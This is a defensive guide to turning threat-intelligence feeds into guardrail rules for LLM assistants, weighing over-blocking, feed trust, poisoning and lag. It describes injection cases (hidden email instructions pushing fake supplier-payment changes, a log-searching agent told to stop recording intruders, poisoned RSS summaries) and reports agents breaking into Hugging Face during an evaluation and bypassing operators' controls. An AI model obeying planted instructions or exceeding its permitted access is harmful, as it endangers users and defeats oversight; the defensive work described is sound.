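# Automatically updating the rules that protect AI systems: threat-intelligence feeds and the risk of over-blocking

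## How blocking rules protect AI systems, and what a threat feed adds

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Organisations that use one usually set an access policy, which is a set of rules for which requests the AI system accepts and which data, tools and actions it may use. A software layer called a guardrail enforces much of this policy. It inspects the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls and can block any of them.

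Attackers keep finding ways around these rules, so the rules become less effective over time. To keep up, a defender can subscribe to a threat-intelligence feed and turn its entries into new rules. The feed is a regularly updated, machine-readable set of reports on attacks and how to recognise them. Software can do some or all of this work, which makes updates faster. The main danger is over-blocking, where a rule that is too broad or too strict blocks legitimate use.

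### A company assistant and three places to stop an attack

An AI assistant connected to a company's mailboxes can read and summarise employees' email, search the company's files and send messages on an employee's behalf. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targets systems of this sort. The email contained a conventional lure for the human reader, an attachment with its password in the message body, and hidden instructions for the AI system that summarises the inbox. An employee might overlook the email, but the assistant could then present it as legitimate or urgent and send the employee back to it. In another of Barracuda's examples, a hidden block in an invoice contained instructions for the summarising model to add a fake priority task of changing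 a supplier's payment details.

A guardrail can act at three points while the assistant handles such an email. It can clean and check the incoming text before the model processes it. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters at this point, and looking for text meant to override earlier instructions. The guardrail can also check the model's output, for example by withholding a summary with a payment request that isn't in the visible email. Or it can check the tool call, the structured request by which a model gets other software to open a file, send a message or pay a bill. A rule on tool calls might require a person to approve payments and changes to supplier details, which Barracuda also recommends.

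Where a rule needs to act depends on how the harm would happen. If hidden text leads the assistant to call a phishing email urgent, the harm comes from an employee believing the summary. There may be no tool call to block, so only a rule on the text going in or coming out can prevent it. If hidden text leads the assistant to email a confidential file to a stranger, the answer on the employee's screen may look normal, so the place to stop it is the tool call. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a similar attack that researchers demonstrated with Morris II, a proof-of-concept worm. A malicious email entered an assistant's database, and the assistant then wrote further emails containing the same malicious text along with sensitive information.

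A large advantage of rules on tool calls is that they don't need to recognise the attack. A ban on sending files outside the company applies whatever text prompted the attempt. But data can still leak to any destination on the ban's list of exceptions. In another demonstration that Help Net Security describes, a coding assistant followed instructions hidden in a documentation page and sent code snippets and cloud access-key data to an outside address that the tool's default settings allowed.

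### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

All of these are cases of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in material the system will process later, such as a web page, document or email, and it is triggered when someone else makes an ordinary request. Help Net Security's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025) describes an indirect injection that fits the company assistant, in which a harmless-looking email sits in the inbox until the assistant retrieves it while helping with another task.

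A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is usually the person typing, and the harm is in the answer. In an indirect injection, the person typing is the victim, and the instruction may look innocent on its own, such as a request to forward a file, which employees make of assistants every day. A filter that looks for dangerous subject matter will therefore catch many jailbreaks but miss this kind of injection, because the problem is the instruction's source.

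Sources define "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" differently, which makes feed entries harder to sort by label. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for ranking software risks, used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection in an earlier edition of its guidance, *LLM01*. The later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection, in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes them as different techniques that people often treat as one. An entry tagged "prompt injection" may therefore describe a user's malicious chat message or a document with malicious instructions planted in it, and the two need rules in different places.

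### Why the rules need updating

Nobody has a method that prevents every new attack. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) say so in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, and add that, to their knowledge, attackers can bypass every current detection system under some conditions. They work at Cisco, which has built a system for updating such protections, so they have an interest in the conclusion. So do the five security-company specialists who told the French technology site Clubic in October 2026 that no model is infallible (*Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*). Their claim is still credible because LLMs do not separate instructions from other data, as the Center for Internet Security points out in a report covered by Help Net Security. A similar weakness in older software allows SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into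 a web form. Programmers can prevent that with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the user's data to the database separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, says that no equivalent exists for prompts, so every mitigation lowers the probability of a successful attack without bringing it to zero. Barracuda's advice to always treat external content as data, separate from instructions, is a sound design aim, but the model itself cannot guarantee that separation.

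Classifiers, trained models that score each input as attack or legitimate, also need updates. They tend to generalise better than signatures, the fixed rules that match an attack by its text or structure, because a reworded attack can evade a fixed pattern and still resemble attacks in the classifier's training data. But Swanda and colleagues note that classifiers frequently misclassify kinds of attack absent from that data, and a newly reported technique may be one of them. Attacks are also rare among ordinary requests, so operators have to run classifiers at very low false-alarm rates, which means missing some attacks. Until a classifier has been retrained on fresh examples, a signature can often block the new attack.

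### From a report to a working rule

The email campaign Barracuda reported can illustrate the stages, though the defender's steps after publication are hypothetical.

Barracuda's report, which comes first, describes a sample and lists four common ways to hide instructions in an email: comments in the email's HTML code, text styled to be invisible, Base64 (an encoding that turns data into plain letters and digits), and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

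Next, a feed operator condenses the report into an entry in one of several formats. The entry describes the technique and lists indicators, which are recognisable signs of an attack, such as a domain name, a file's digital fingerprint or a piece of prompt text. Errors can enter at this step. The sample came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. If the operator lists that domain as an indicator and a defender blocks it, the defender's company stops receiving mail from a public body, while the attacker can move to another address.

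A person or a program then writes a rule based on the entry. The rule might quarantine every email that contains hidden text, or it might deliver the email as usual but strip the hidden text from the assistant's copy. The same entry supports both rules, but they differ greatly in how much they disrupt users.

The defender tests each candidate rule on samples of the attack and on a store of ordinary mail. Ordinary mail is full of hidden text: newsletters use styling to conceal a preview line, email programs leave comments in the code, attachments are encoded in Base64, and Persian spelling needs a zero-width character. The quarantine rule would therefore delay much of the company's mail. The stripping rule would do far less harm, though it could still damage text in languages that rely on invisible characters.

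If a candidate rule passes, the defender releases it, ideally in shadow mode at first, which means running it on live traffic and recording what it would block without blocking anything. The defender then activates the rule for a small share of traffic before extending it to the rest. Afterward, someone reviews what the rule caught, what it missed and which users complained, and then keeps, narrows or withdraws it.

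"Automatic updates" can mean automating any of three steps. A defender may automate collection, so that software fetches and ranks new reports; rule writing, so that a program drafts the signature; or enforcement, so that a new rule goes live and starts blocking without anyone's approval. A defender can automate any of these steps without the others. At Cisco, for instance, software collects reports nightly and scores them, while people write the signatures. A mistake in automated collection wastes some of an analyst's time or leaves a report unread, and reviewers can catch a bad draft before it goes live. A mistake in automated enforcement affects users immediately, which is why most of the later argument about automation concerns that step.

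Automated collection carries its own risk because software processes text that attackers wrote. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point told Clubic about a firm that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders put an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, and an agent obeyed it and stopped recording their activity. The story is second-hand and the firm is unnamed. But a model that summarises attack reports for a feed is exposed to the same kind of attack, so it should not be able to change a rule on its own.

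### Counting a rule's mistakes

Testing a rule means counting the attacks it misses and the legitimate requests it flags. In this invented example, the company's guardrail checks 1,000 requests, 20 of which are attacks, and a new rule gives the following result.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

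Four measures come out of the table:

- The base rate is the share of all requests that are attacks: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of attacks that the rule catches: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the rule wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are attacks: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this rule as catching 90% of attacks with a 5% false-positive rate. Yet nearly three in four of its flags are mistakes, so an employee whose message it blocks has probably done nothing wrong. Both descriptions are accurate because recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, while precision combines the rows and so depends on how many attacks there are. If attacks are rarer, the same rule's precision falls further, and on a large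 service the mistaken flags can account for most of the harm from its errors. Accuracy, the share of all requests that the rule judges correctly, is close to useless here, because this rule scores 94.9% while a rule that never flags anything would score 98%.

A defender therefore needs some idea of the base rate, but the public record of incidents is hard to use, as OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications shows. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported in August that practitioners had ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, though it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. The project had checked its vote against data for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail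 to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so prompt injection's first place mostly reflects expert opinion.

OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project calls this the "defense effect". The explanation is plausible, and companies have little reason to publish attacks they stopped, but the count would also be low if few attackers were trying. Distinguishing between these explanations would require figures on blocked attempts, which a collection of public incidents does not include. The collection also can't provide a base rate, because it counts only the failures that became public, out of an unknown number of requests. The company with the assistant has to estimate its base rate from its own traffic.

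The vote and the incident data agree much better on another risk, excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. An LLM has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, so a manipulated or mistaken output can lead to a damaging action. For prompt injection, OWASP similarly advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, repeated this advice when OWASP (2026) promoted the new edition in September. For the company assistant, that would mean spending less effort on recognising every malicious email and more on deciding which files it can open and whom it can write to.

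Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he accepts the principle but expects the industry to respond with yet another gate or approval step. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run, so defenders would do better to detect failures quickly, find the cause and let the system adapt. He is right that a gate written once will go stale. But if defenders rely on feedback alone, somebody has to suffer the failure first, and adapting later can't recover a file the assistant has already emailed. A feed at least lets a company learn from an attack on somebody else.

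## Choosing feeds and deciding which entries to trust

How much a company can learn from an attack on someone else depends on what the feed includes. Some feeds list the web addresses where an attack appeared. Others give the attacker's words, and a few supply a finished rule. Many are streams of articles about techniques and incidents. Feeds vary greatly in how much of their content software can act on without a person's help.

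| What the entry contains | What software can do with it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Domain or web address | Block or flag any contact with it | Blocking a service that attackers share with everyone else |
| Prompt text | Search inputs and old logs for the same words | Missing a reworded version |
| Detection rule | Run it on each input or tool call | Flagging legitimate requests that resemble the attack |
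| Description of a technique | Sort other entries by it, but block nothing | Counting a technique as covered because someone has named it |
| Incident report | Very little, unless it names packages, files or addresses | Guessing at a cause that the report leaves out |

### Addresses

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its web traffic data for pages that carry instructions aimed at AI systems. Its report ends with a list of 16 sites or pages and three payment links, which a web filter could load unchanged. The list fairly records what the team found, but a company would be unwise to block everything on it.

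One of the pages is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses with 24 separate injection attempts, all meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page. Another is a blog article about accessibility settings, whose code includes a hidden instruction to print one word millions of times. Unit 42 puts this second page in its lowest severity class, which it describes as playful, protective or non-malicious. A filter that blocks both pages protects employees from the scam but also keeps them from reading the accessibility article.

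The payment links are riskier to handle. Two lead to Stripe and one to PayPal, and each full link identifies a single payee, so a rule on the full link blocks an agent's payments to that account only. But a filter that works only on domain names has to shorten the entry to its domain, which cuts the company off from all of Stripe or PayPal even if the original entry was accurate.

Severity labels need care too. Unit 42 graded each case by the attacker's apparent intent because it had little view of which attempts worked. A page that tells an AI system to delete its database therefore counts as critical whether or not any system would obey. The team knew of no confirmed case of the advertisement trick working on a reviewing system in real use. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the intents it recorded, while the most common intent, at 28.6%, was only to make the model produce irrelevant output.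 A defender who sorts entries by severity should record separately whether anybody has seen the attack succeed.

In the email example from the previous section, the better rule stripped hidden text from the assistant's copy. Stripping would not help against the most common way attackers placed their text on these web pages, which was plain visible text, at 37.8%.

### Prompt text and rules: how a PromptIntel record travels

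The security researcher Thomas Roccia built PromptIntel, a platform for collecting hostile prompts, and introduced the term "indicator of prompt compromise". According to dogesec, a maker of threat-intelligence software, the term extends the older idea of an indicator of compromise to a prompt and the intent behind it. Roccia sorts these indicators into four categories: manipulation of the prompt, abuse of legitimate functions, suspicious patterns and abnormal outputs.

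In a second article, dogesec follows a November 2025 record through the whole process. A contributor had submitted a prompt that asks a model to write code that receives commands over a network and runs them, a typical part of remote-control malware. The record contains the prompt's text, a category, a severity, the fingerprints of six malware files and a detection rule.

The rule is in NOVA, a rule language that Roccia developed for prompts. A NOVA rule can combine three ways of matching:

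- Keyword matching looks for fixed words or for patterns of characters.
- Semantic matching measures how close an input is in meaning to a sentence that the rule's author wrote, and it fires above a threshold that the author chose.
- Model-based matching asks an LLM a question about the input, for instance whether it requests remote command execution.

A final line states which combination counts as a match. In this record, an input must contain several keywords and also pass either a semantic test or the model's check. dogesec recommends NOVA because its rules keep working when attackers rephrase, but that depends on this final line. Because this rule requires the keywords, the other tests can only narrow down what the keywords have already caught. The rule is also likely to match requests from a programmer building an ordinary remote-administration tool, who would ask for much the same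 code. The model's check sends hostile text to another LLM, which then needs protection too.

To send the record to other companies, dogesec converts it to STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat data. STIX has objects for things like files, domains and threat actors, but none for a prompt, so dogesec defined one. The converted bundle holds the prompt as an observed fact and the NOVA rule as an indicator, a judgement that an analyst may later revise. Other objects represent the record's author, the malware files and the threat actor, with links between them.

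The conversion is mechanical, and some fields lose their meaning. The example record lists its threat actor as "anonymous researcher", so a program that follows the mapping creates a threat actor with that name. Nobody had rated the record, so its average rating was zero, and the mapping copies that zero into the confidence field, where it looks like a judgement that the entry is worthless. The record also has a severity of medium, while the rule inside it is marked high. An analyst would quickly resolve these problems, but a program that ranks thousands of entries by these fields would not detect them.

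Companies can also import PromptIntel's records through a connector for OpenCTI, a platform for managing threat intelligence. According to Filigran, which makes OpenCTI, the connector turns every prompt into an indicator that matches its exact text, and adds a second indicator if the record has a NOVA rule. It calculates a score from severity and community ratings, so the score mixes how harmful an attack would be with how highly people rate the entry. A subscriber should check which of the two indicators its guardrail can run. If it cannot run NOVA rules, only the exact-text indicator works, even though the console shows both.

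### Why exact text is a weak indicator

dogesec began with exact-text indicators and gave them up for NOVA rules. An exact-text indicator fails as soon as the attacker changes a word or the formatting, or inserts a character that readers cannot see. It also takes no account of where the text came from, which is often all that separates an indirect injection from an ordinary request.

A rule about the technique describes what the attacker has to do whatever the wording, such as placing instructions for an AI system where a human reader won't see them. The 24 attempts on the scam page are all aimed at getting the same approval, but the attacker varied the hiding place, the encoding and even the language, so a defender who copied the strings would need a separate indicator for nearly every one. A rule that lets through only what a human visitor would see removes most of them at once, including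 ones that nobody has reported yet.

Matching exact text is still useful when the string is long and distinctive. Such a string almost never occurs in legitimate traffic, and searching old logs for it is an easy way to find out whether a known campaign has already reached the company. Short strings are less reliable because attackers vary them easily and employees quote them in support tickets and security training. Technique rules catch more variants but also flag more legitimate requests. The next section covers measurements of how much more they catch, using Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of such rules.

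### Techniques and incident reports

Catalogues of attack techniques are growing quickly. In July 2026 the security company CrowdStrike added 18 prompt-injection techniques to a catalogue that now has more than 200, according to a brief in CraftedSignal's threat feed. Each entry describes a method, such as an instruction that takes effect only after a delay. Software can't use that description as a blocking rule, but defenders can use the catalogue to sort their indicators by technique. dogesec links its indicators to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and a defender who does the same can see which techniques have no rule.

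Incident reports vary more in how much of their content a program can use. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarizes OWASP's round-up for the third quarter of 2026. It covers a wave of malware that compromised more than 170 software packages, which a defender can match by name and version. It also covers an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The round-up's advice from that incident, on isolating networks and limiting credentials, is good, but a program can't load it.

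Many reports also leave out details that a rule writer would need. Manifold Security, an AI security company, examined 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the root cause was fully disclosed in only 24% of them, and the exact model and version in 12%. The median disclosure came 70 days after the first harmful action. A defender who writes a rule from an incomplete report has to guess at the mechanism, and will tend to make the rule too broad to be safe.

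### MoltThreats, a feed that agents read themselves

PromptIntel also runs a feed that doesn't need a security team. PromptIntel's *MoltThreats* (2026) is a skill, a set of written instructions that an AI agent loads to gain a new ability. An agent with this skill fetches the feed every two days and copies the entries into a local policy file called SHIELD.md. Before the agent installs another skill, calls a tool, contacts an outside address or reads a password, it must compare the action with the file and record a decision. It can log the action and continue, ask the user, or block the action. If several entries match, the strictest one applies.

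Copies of the skill differ on whether new protections apply automatically. Version 0.6.0, which PromptIntel dated 8 February 2026, instructs agents to apply protections automatically and has no section on consent. Version 0.6.3, released three days later and the latest on ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, requires the user to agree before the first blocking rule takes effect. After that, new blocking rules can take effect with each update, and the agent only has to inform the user. Rules that log an action or ask for approval never need consent. If users withdraw their consent, the agent asks them before each block. They can also switch automatic enforcement off.

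The new version's introduction still promises automatic protection, although its header says the skill takes no autonomous actions. PromptIntel's skill also requests a platform setting that stops the model from starting it unprompted, but a security scan on its ClawHub page found that the marketplace had this setting switched off. That leaves the agent to enforce the user's consent on itself. The scan rated the skill "suspicious" with medium confidence because of this and similar mismatches, and advised users to have a way to override false positives. ClawHub's later listing gives the verdict "clean". Neither result suggests that the skill is malicious, but relying on the agent to enforce consent is weak protection.

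The same weakness affects the policy file. Its specification, Nova Hunting's *shield.md*, acknowledges that the model can ignore the policy, that an injection can try to override it, and that compliance varies from run to run. The specification describes the file as an early guardrail that reduces accidental risk, not a security boundary. A planned next version would move enforcement outside the model. Until then, the policy sits in the same context as the injected instructions it is meant to guard against.

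The rule language has conditions for skill names, outside addresses and file paths, but not for the text of a prompt, and a rule can join conditions only with "or". Yet one sample rule in PromptIntel's own instructions blocks any skill that has "weather" in its name and also requests access to credentials. An agent that applies only the part the language can express will block every weather skill. Another sample rule blocks all traffic to a public service for testing automated messages between programs. Attackers send stolen data there, but developers also use it every day, so this rule has the same problem as blocking Stripe.

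MoltThreats also attaches a confidence value to each entry. At 0.85 or above, the agent applies the entry's action. Below that, it asks the user, unless the entry is a blocking rule of critical severity, which it applies without asking. This exception is a mistake because severity measures how bad an attack would be if the report were true, which doesn't make a doubtful report more reliable.

### SAFE and other sharing bodies

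Companies usually investigate AI incidents privately, so other companies don't learn from them. In August 2026, a week after NVIDIA launched it, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations, proposed a remedy, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies. Where appropriate, it could then publish detection rules and machine-readable policies, which would make it a feed in the sense used here.

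Under the draft, members would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive adds that they would notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours. They would also preserve prompts, tool calls and permissions, the sort of evidence missing from many of the incidents Manifold examined.

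The near misses may be the most useful part. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, though other companies with similar systems need to know about it. He also says that agent failures often leave no signature to match. If he is right, much of what SAFE publishes will be advice on controls. The draft recommendations listed in Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) are consistent with this. They include refusing outbound network connections by default and stopping an agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear.

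There is nothing to subscribe to yet. When the Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026, its *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents of the summer, were not members of the Alliance when it proposed SAFE.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security, similar to the centres through which banks and power companies exchange threat data. Federal agencies have since issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a step for notifying the government but does not mention an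 AI-ISAC. A defender should not plan around an AI-ISAC until it offers entries that software can load.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies that only use the developers' models can't read the entries, but they will benefit when a developer uses the information to make a fix. Such closed groups can also help their members' customers in the security industry. For example, Unit 42 gave its findings on web injections to the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use shared reports to update their own products.

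### Poisoned entries

The bad entries described so far were honest mistakes, but an attacker can also create one on purpose. Researchers worked out how in 2006, while studying defenses against worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers without human help. Worms spread faster than people could write signatures for them, so researchers had built generators that collected suspicious network traffic, found what the samples had in common and turned it into a blocking rule. Attackers could influence that rule because they wrote the samples.

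*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how an attacker can make an automatically generated worm signature useless. The attacker adds the same irrelevant features to every early copy of the worm, so the generator includes them in the signature. Later copies leave out one of these features, and the signature no longer matches. Checking the labels doesn't help, because every sample really is a worm.

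In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) described how an attacker can make a filter block ordinary users. The attacker sends suspicious-looking traffic that contains pieces of ordinary requests, and the signature generator makes a signature from those pieces. A year later, Chung and Mok argued that testing each new signature on a store of normal traffic isn't enough to prevent this, because an attacker can target legitimate requests that are too new or too rare to be in the store.

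Both attacks carry over to AI systems. If a company drafts rules automatically from reported injection emails, an attacker could build those emails around a supplier's real invoice template, and a program looking for shared text might well pick the supplier's standard footer as the text to block. If a feed accepts public reports, an attacker can simply file a false report that a competitor's product steals passwords. A poisoned entry puts a new bad rule into every subscriber's system, whereas the attacks covered in the section on over-blocking set off existing rules against other users.

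An entry can also attack the software that reads it, as the intruders' web requests did to the log-searching agent in the previous section. *Prompt injection via RSS* (2026), an essay on feeds in a common news format, describes an entry whose text tells a summarising model to play down a genuine warning. The analyst sees a normal-looking summary and has no reason to open the original. Removing every entry that contains attack text would also remove the information these feeds exist to provide. Unit 42 opens its report with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below it, but the notice is only more text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it.

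MoltThreats is especially exposed here, because the most important field of each entry is an instruction that other agents carry out. A safer design would have an ordinary program check that field against the short list of permitted conditions and reject anything else, so that the free text never reaches the model. If a model must summarise entries, the essay on RSS suggests processing each one in isolation and comparing the summary with the raw data. A summary that reports "no critical issues" would then raise an alarm if the entries contained critical scores.

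### What makes an entry believable

A digital signature is the easiest check. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) reports that NVIDIA already signs some agent skills so that users can verify where a skill came from and whether anyone has changed it since publication. A feed could sign its entries in the same way. This would stop tampering on the way to the subscriber, but it would not catch a false report that the operator had accepted and signed.

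Scoring sources by their record helps in deciding which entries to trust, provided the score doesn't lump different kinds of entry together. Suppose a source has published 100 entries, ten of them domain blocks, and its operator later withdrew two of the domain blocks. The source is 98% reliable overall but only 80% reliable on domain blocks, the kind of entry that does the most damage when wrong. An attacker can also exploit scoring by filing accurate reports for months to earn trust for a single false one. MoltThreats is open to this attack because it keeps a reputation for each reporting agent.

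Publishing an entry requires more than a good reputation: several agents must observe the same behaviour, the observations must be spread over time, and human maintainers must review the entry. These sensible checks would stop a careless forger, but one person can run several agents, and five feeds that repeat the same blog post provide only one observation. Trust should depend on the number of separate original observations, so an entry should record who saw the attack and on which system.

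Reproducing the attack gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on trusting anyone. The defender runs the reported sample against an isolated copy of its own assistant, with fake data and no outside connections, and sees whether the attack works. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, since models don't respond the same way every time and the report may omit the model version. A successful attempt shows that the attack is real, but not that the proposed rule is the right response. For example, an agent might pay a scammer through a Stripe link, but blocking all of Stripe would still be wrong. The rule therefore needs its own test on legitimate traffic.

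A person should make the final decision on any entry that would block something many people use. The reviewer needs to see the original evidence, the exact rule, and a count of last month's legitimate requests that the rule would have stopped. MoltThreats has the agent ask one yes-or-no question, and people who get many such questions will soon approve them without reading. It is better to ask rarely and let narrow entries, such as one that blocks a single malicious file, take effect once they pass the automated checks.

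### A checklist for admitting a feed

1. Read a month of past entries and note which kinds the company's guardrail can run without changing them.
2. Find out who may submit reports, who reviews them and whether the operator names the original observer.
3. Verify the signature on each entry, and reject entries that have changed since publication.
4. Check that every entry has an expiry date and that the company's software removes the rule when the operator withdraws the entry.
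5. Store severity, confidence and evidence of success in separate fields, and never let high severity make up for low confidence.
6. Keep a list of domains, suppliers and tools that no feed entry may block without a person's approval.
7. Read entries with an ordinary program where possible, and give any model that summarises them no power to change rules.
8. Start with logging only, and allow a feed to block only the kinds of entry on which it has built up a good record.

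## Measuring how late a feed is and what it misses

An accurate feed can still fail a subscriber if an entry arrives after the attack has done its damage or never arrives at all. Lag is the time from an attack's first use to when a defender's rule blocks it. Coverage is the share of real attacks, including variants, that a feed reports or a rule set catches. A vendor's figures for lag and coverage mean little unless the vendor also says which event it measured lag from and which attacks it counted.

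### Where the hours go

Eight events lead to a working rule. Someone first uses the attack, someone discovers it, and someone publishes a report. The defender then collects and analyses the report, and writes, tests and releases a rule. In this invented case, the whole process takes 94 hours.

| Interval | Hours |
|---|---|
| First use to publication, including the time before anyone discovers the attack | 48 |
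| Publication to collection by the defender's software | 24 |
| Analysis | 4 |
| Writing the rule | 6 |
| Test and release | 12 |
| Total | 94 |

Automating everything after publication can remove at most 46 of these hours, because the first 48 pass before there is anything to collect. Saving all 46 would mean releasing the rule untested. If the company keeps its 12 hours for testing and release, it can save at most 34 hours and remains exposed for 60.

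The easiest and safest way to reduce the delay is to have software look for new reports every hour. This would cut the 24-hour wait for collection to an hour or less, saving at least 23 hours, which is more than the company would save by removing analysis, writing and tests. If reports appear evenly through the day, a nightly collection like Cisco's delays a report by 12 hours on average, and MoltThreats' two-day cycle delays it by 24 hours.

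A feed's delay in hours is only a rough guide to harm, because other attackers can copy an attack once a report is public. Data on software updates give some idea of how much the delay after publication matters. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) studied some 350 campaigns by professional hacking groups between 2008 and 2020, and calculated how companies would have fared with different updating habits. Companies that waited one month to update would have had 4.9 times the odds of compromise of those that updated immediately, and companies that waited three months would have had 9.1 times the odds. Speed helped this much because most of the campaigns used publicly known flaws. But an attack would still have succeeded against the immediate updaters 14% to 33% of the time, which is roughly the risk that speed alone can't remove.

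Some published lag figures leave out most of the wait. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building AI agents. Four days later, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed test cases that assumed Agent Threat Rules, the open rule collection, could detect attacks on them. The project released two new rules that same morning. Its package page, *agent-threat-rules*, gives the end-to-end time as 2 hours 16 minutes, but this starts from the test cases, about four days after Microsoft published the flaws. The new rules matched only two of the four test cases.

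### Six measures of a feed

Li, Dunn and colleagues compared public and private threat feeds in *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019) and proposed a standard set of measures for them. They developed these measures for conventional indicators such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, but most also work for prompts.

| Measure | Definition | Caution for AI-attack feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of indicators the feed publishes in a given period | Fifty rewordings of one prompt count as fifty |
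| Differential contribution | Share of one feed's indicators that a second feed lacks | Rewording makes two feeds look more different than they are |
| Exclusive contribution | Share of a feed's indicators that no other feed in the comparison has | Invented entries raise it |
| Latency | Time from an indicator's first appearance in any of the feeds to its appearance in this one | The earliest feed scores zero, however old the attack is |
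| Accuracy | Share of a feed's indicators that belong there | Someone has to rerun the attack to check |
| Coverage | Share of all relevant indicators that the feed contains | Nobody has the complete list |

Suppose feed A lists 200 prompts. Ten of them are also in feed B, and another 30 are in feed C. A's differential contribution relative to B is 190 out of 200, or 95%, while its exclusive contribution is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The 80% is more useful to a company that already subscribes to B and C, because it is the share of A's prompts that would be new to the company.

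Latency is the measure buyers are most likely to misread. It measures how far a feed lags behind other feeds, so it leaves out the time before any of them published. If every feed adds an attack from the same blog post three weeks late, all of them can still have a latency of a few minutes.

### What studies of conventional feeds found

Li and colleagues found that most feeds had no indicators in common and that many entries were false positives, according to Di Tizio and colleagues' summary. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study for an average overlap of no more than 4.5%. Paid feeds also overlap little. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared what two commercial services published on 22 hacking groups and found an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0%, according to *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source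 Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026).

Low overlap between two feeds is a good reason to doubt that one feed is enough, but it doesn't show how much is missing. If feeds A and B drew their entries independently from the same pool of attacks, the share of B's entries that also appear in A would estimate A's coverage of the pool, so an overlap of 4% would mean that A lists about 4% of those attacks. Real feeds aren't independent, though. Feeds that specialise in different threats overlap little even if each covers its own field well, and feeds that copy each other overlap a lot even if both miss most attacks.

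Kodituwakku and colleagues recorded when 16 providers published indicators (internet addresses and domains) linked to each of six critical software flaws from 2023. The first indicators came 2 to 30 days after the flaw's official listing, and the rest followed over several weeks. For a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, the first batch contained 44% of the 149 addresses that the providers eventually published. Five days later they had published 98%, and the last few took another 24 days. A company that loads the entry for a flaw once and never checks it again can therefore miss more than half of the indicators.

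The MOVEit case also shows that measuring from the official listing can be misleading. Emeksiz and colleagues date the start of mass exploitation to 27 May 2023. The official listing came on 3 June, and the first addresses appeared 30 days later. A company that relied on these 16 providers would have waited about 37 days for an address to block.

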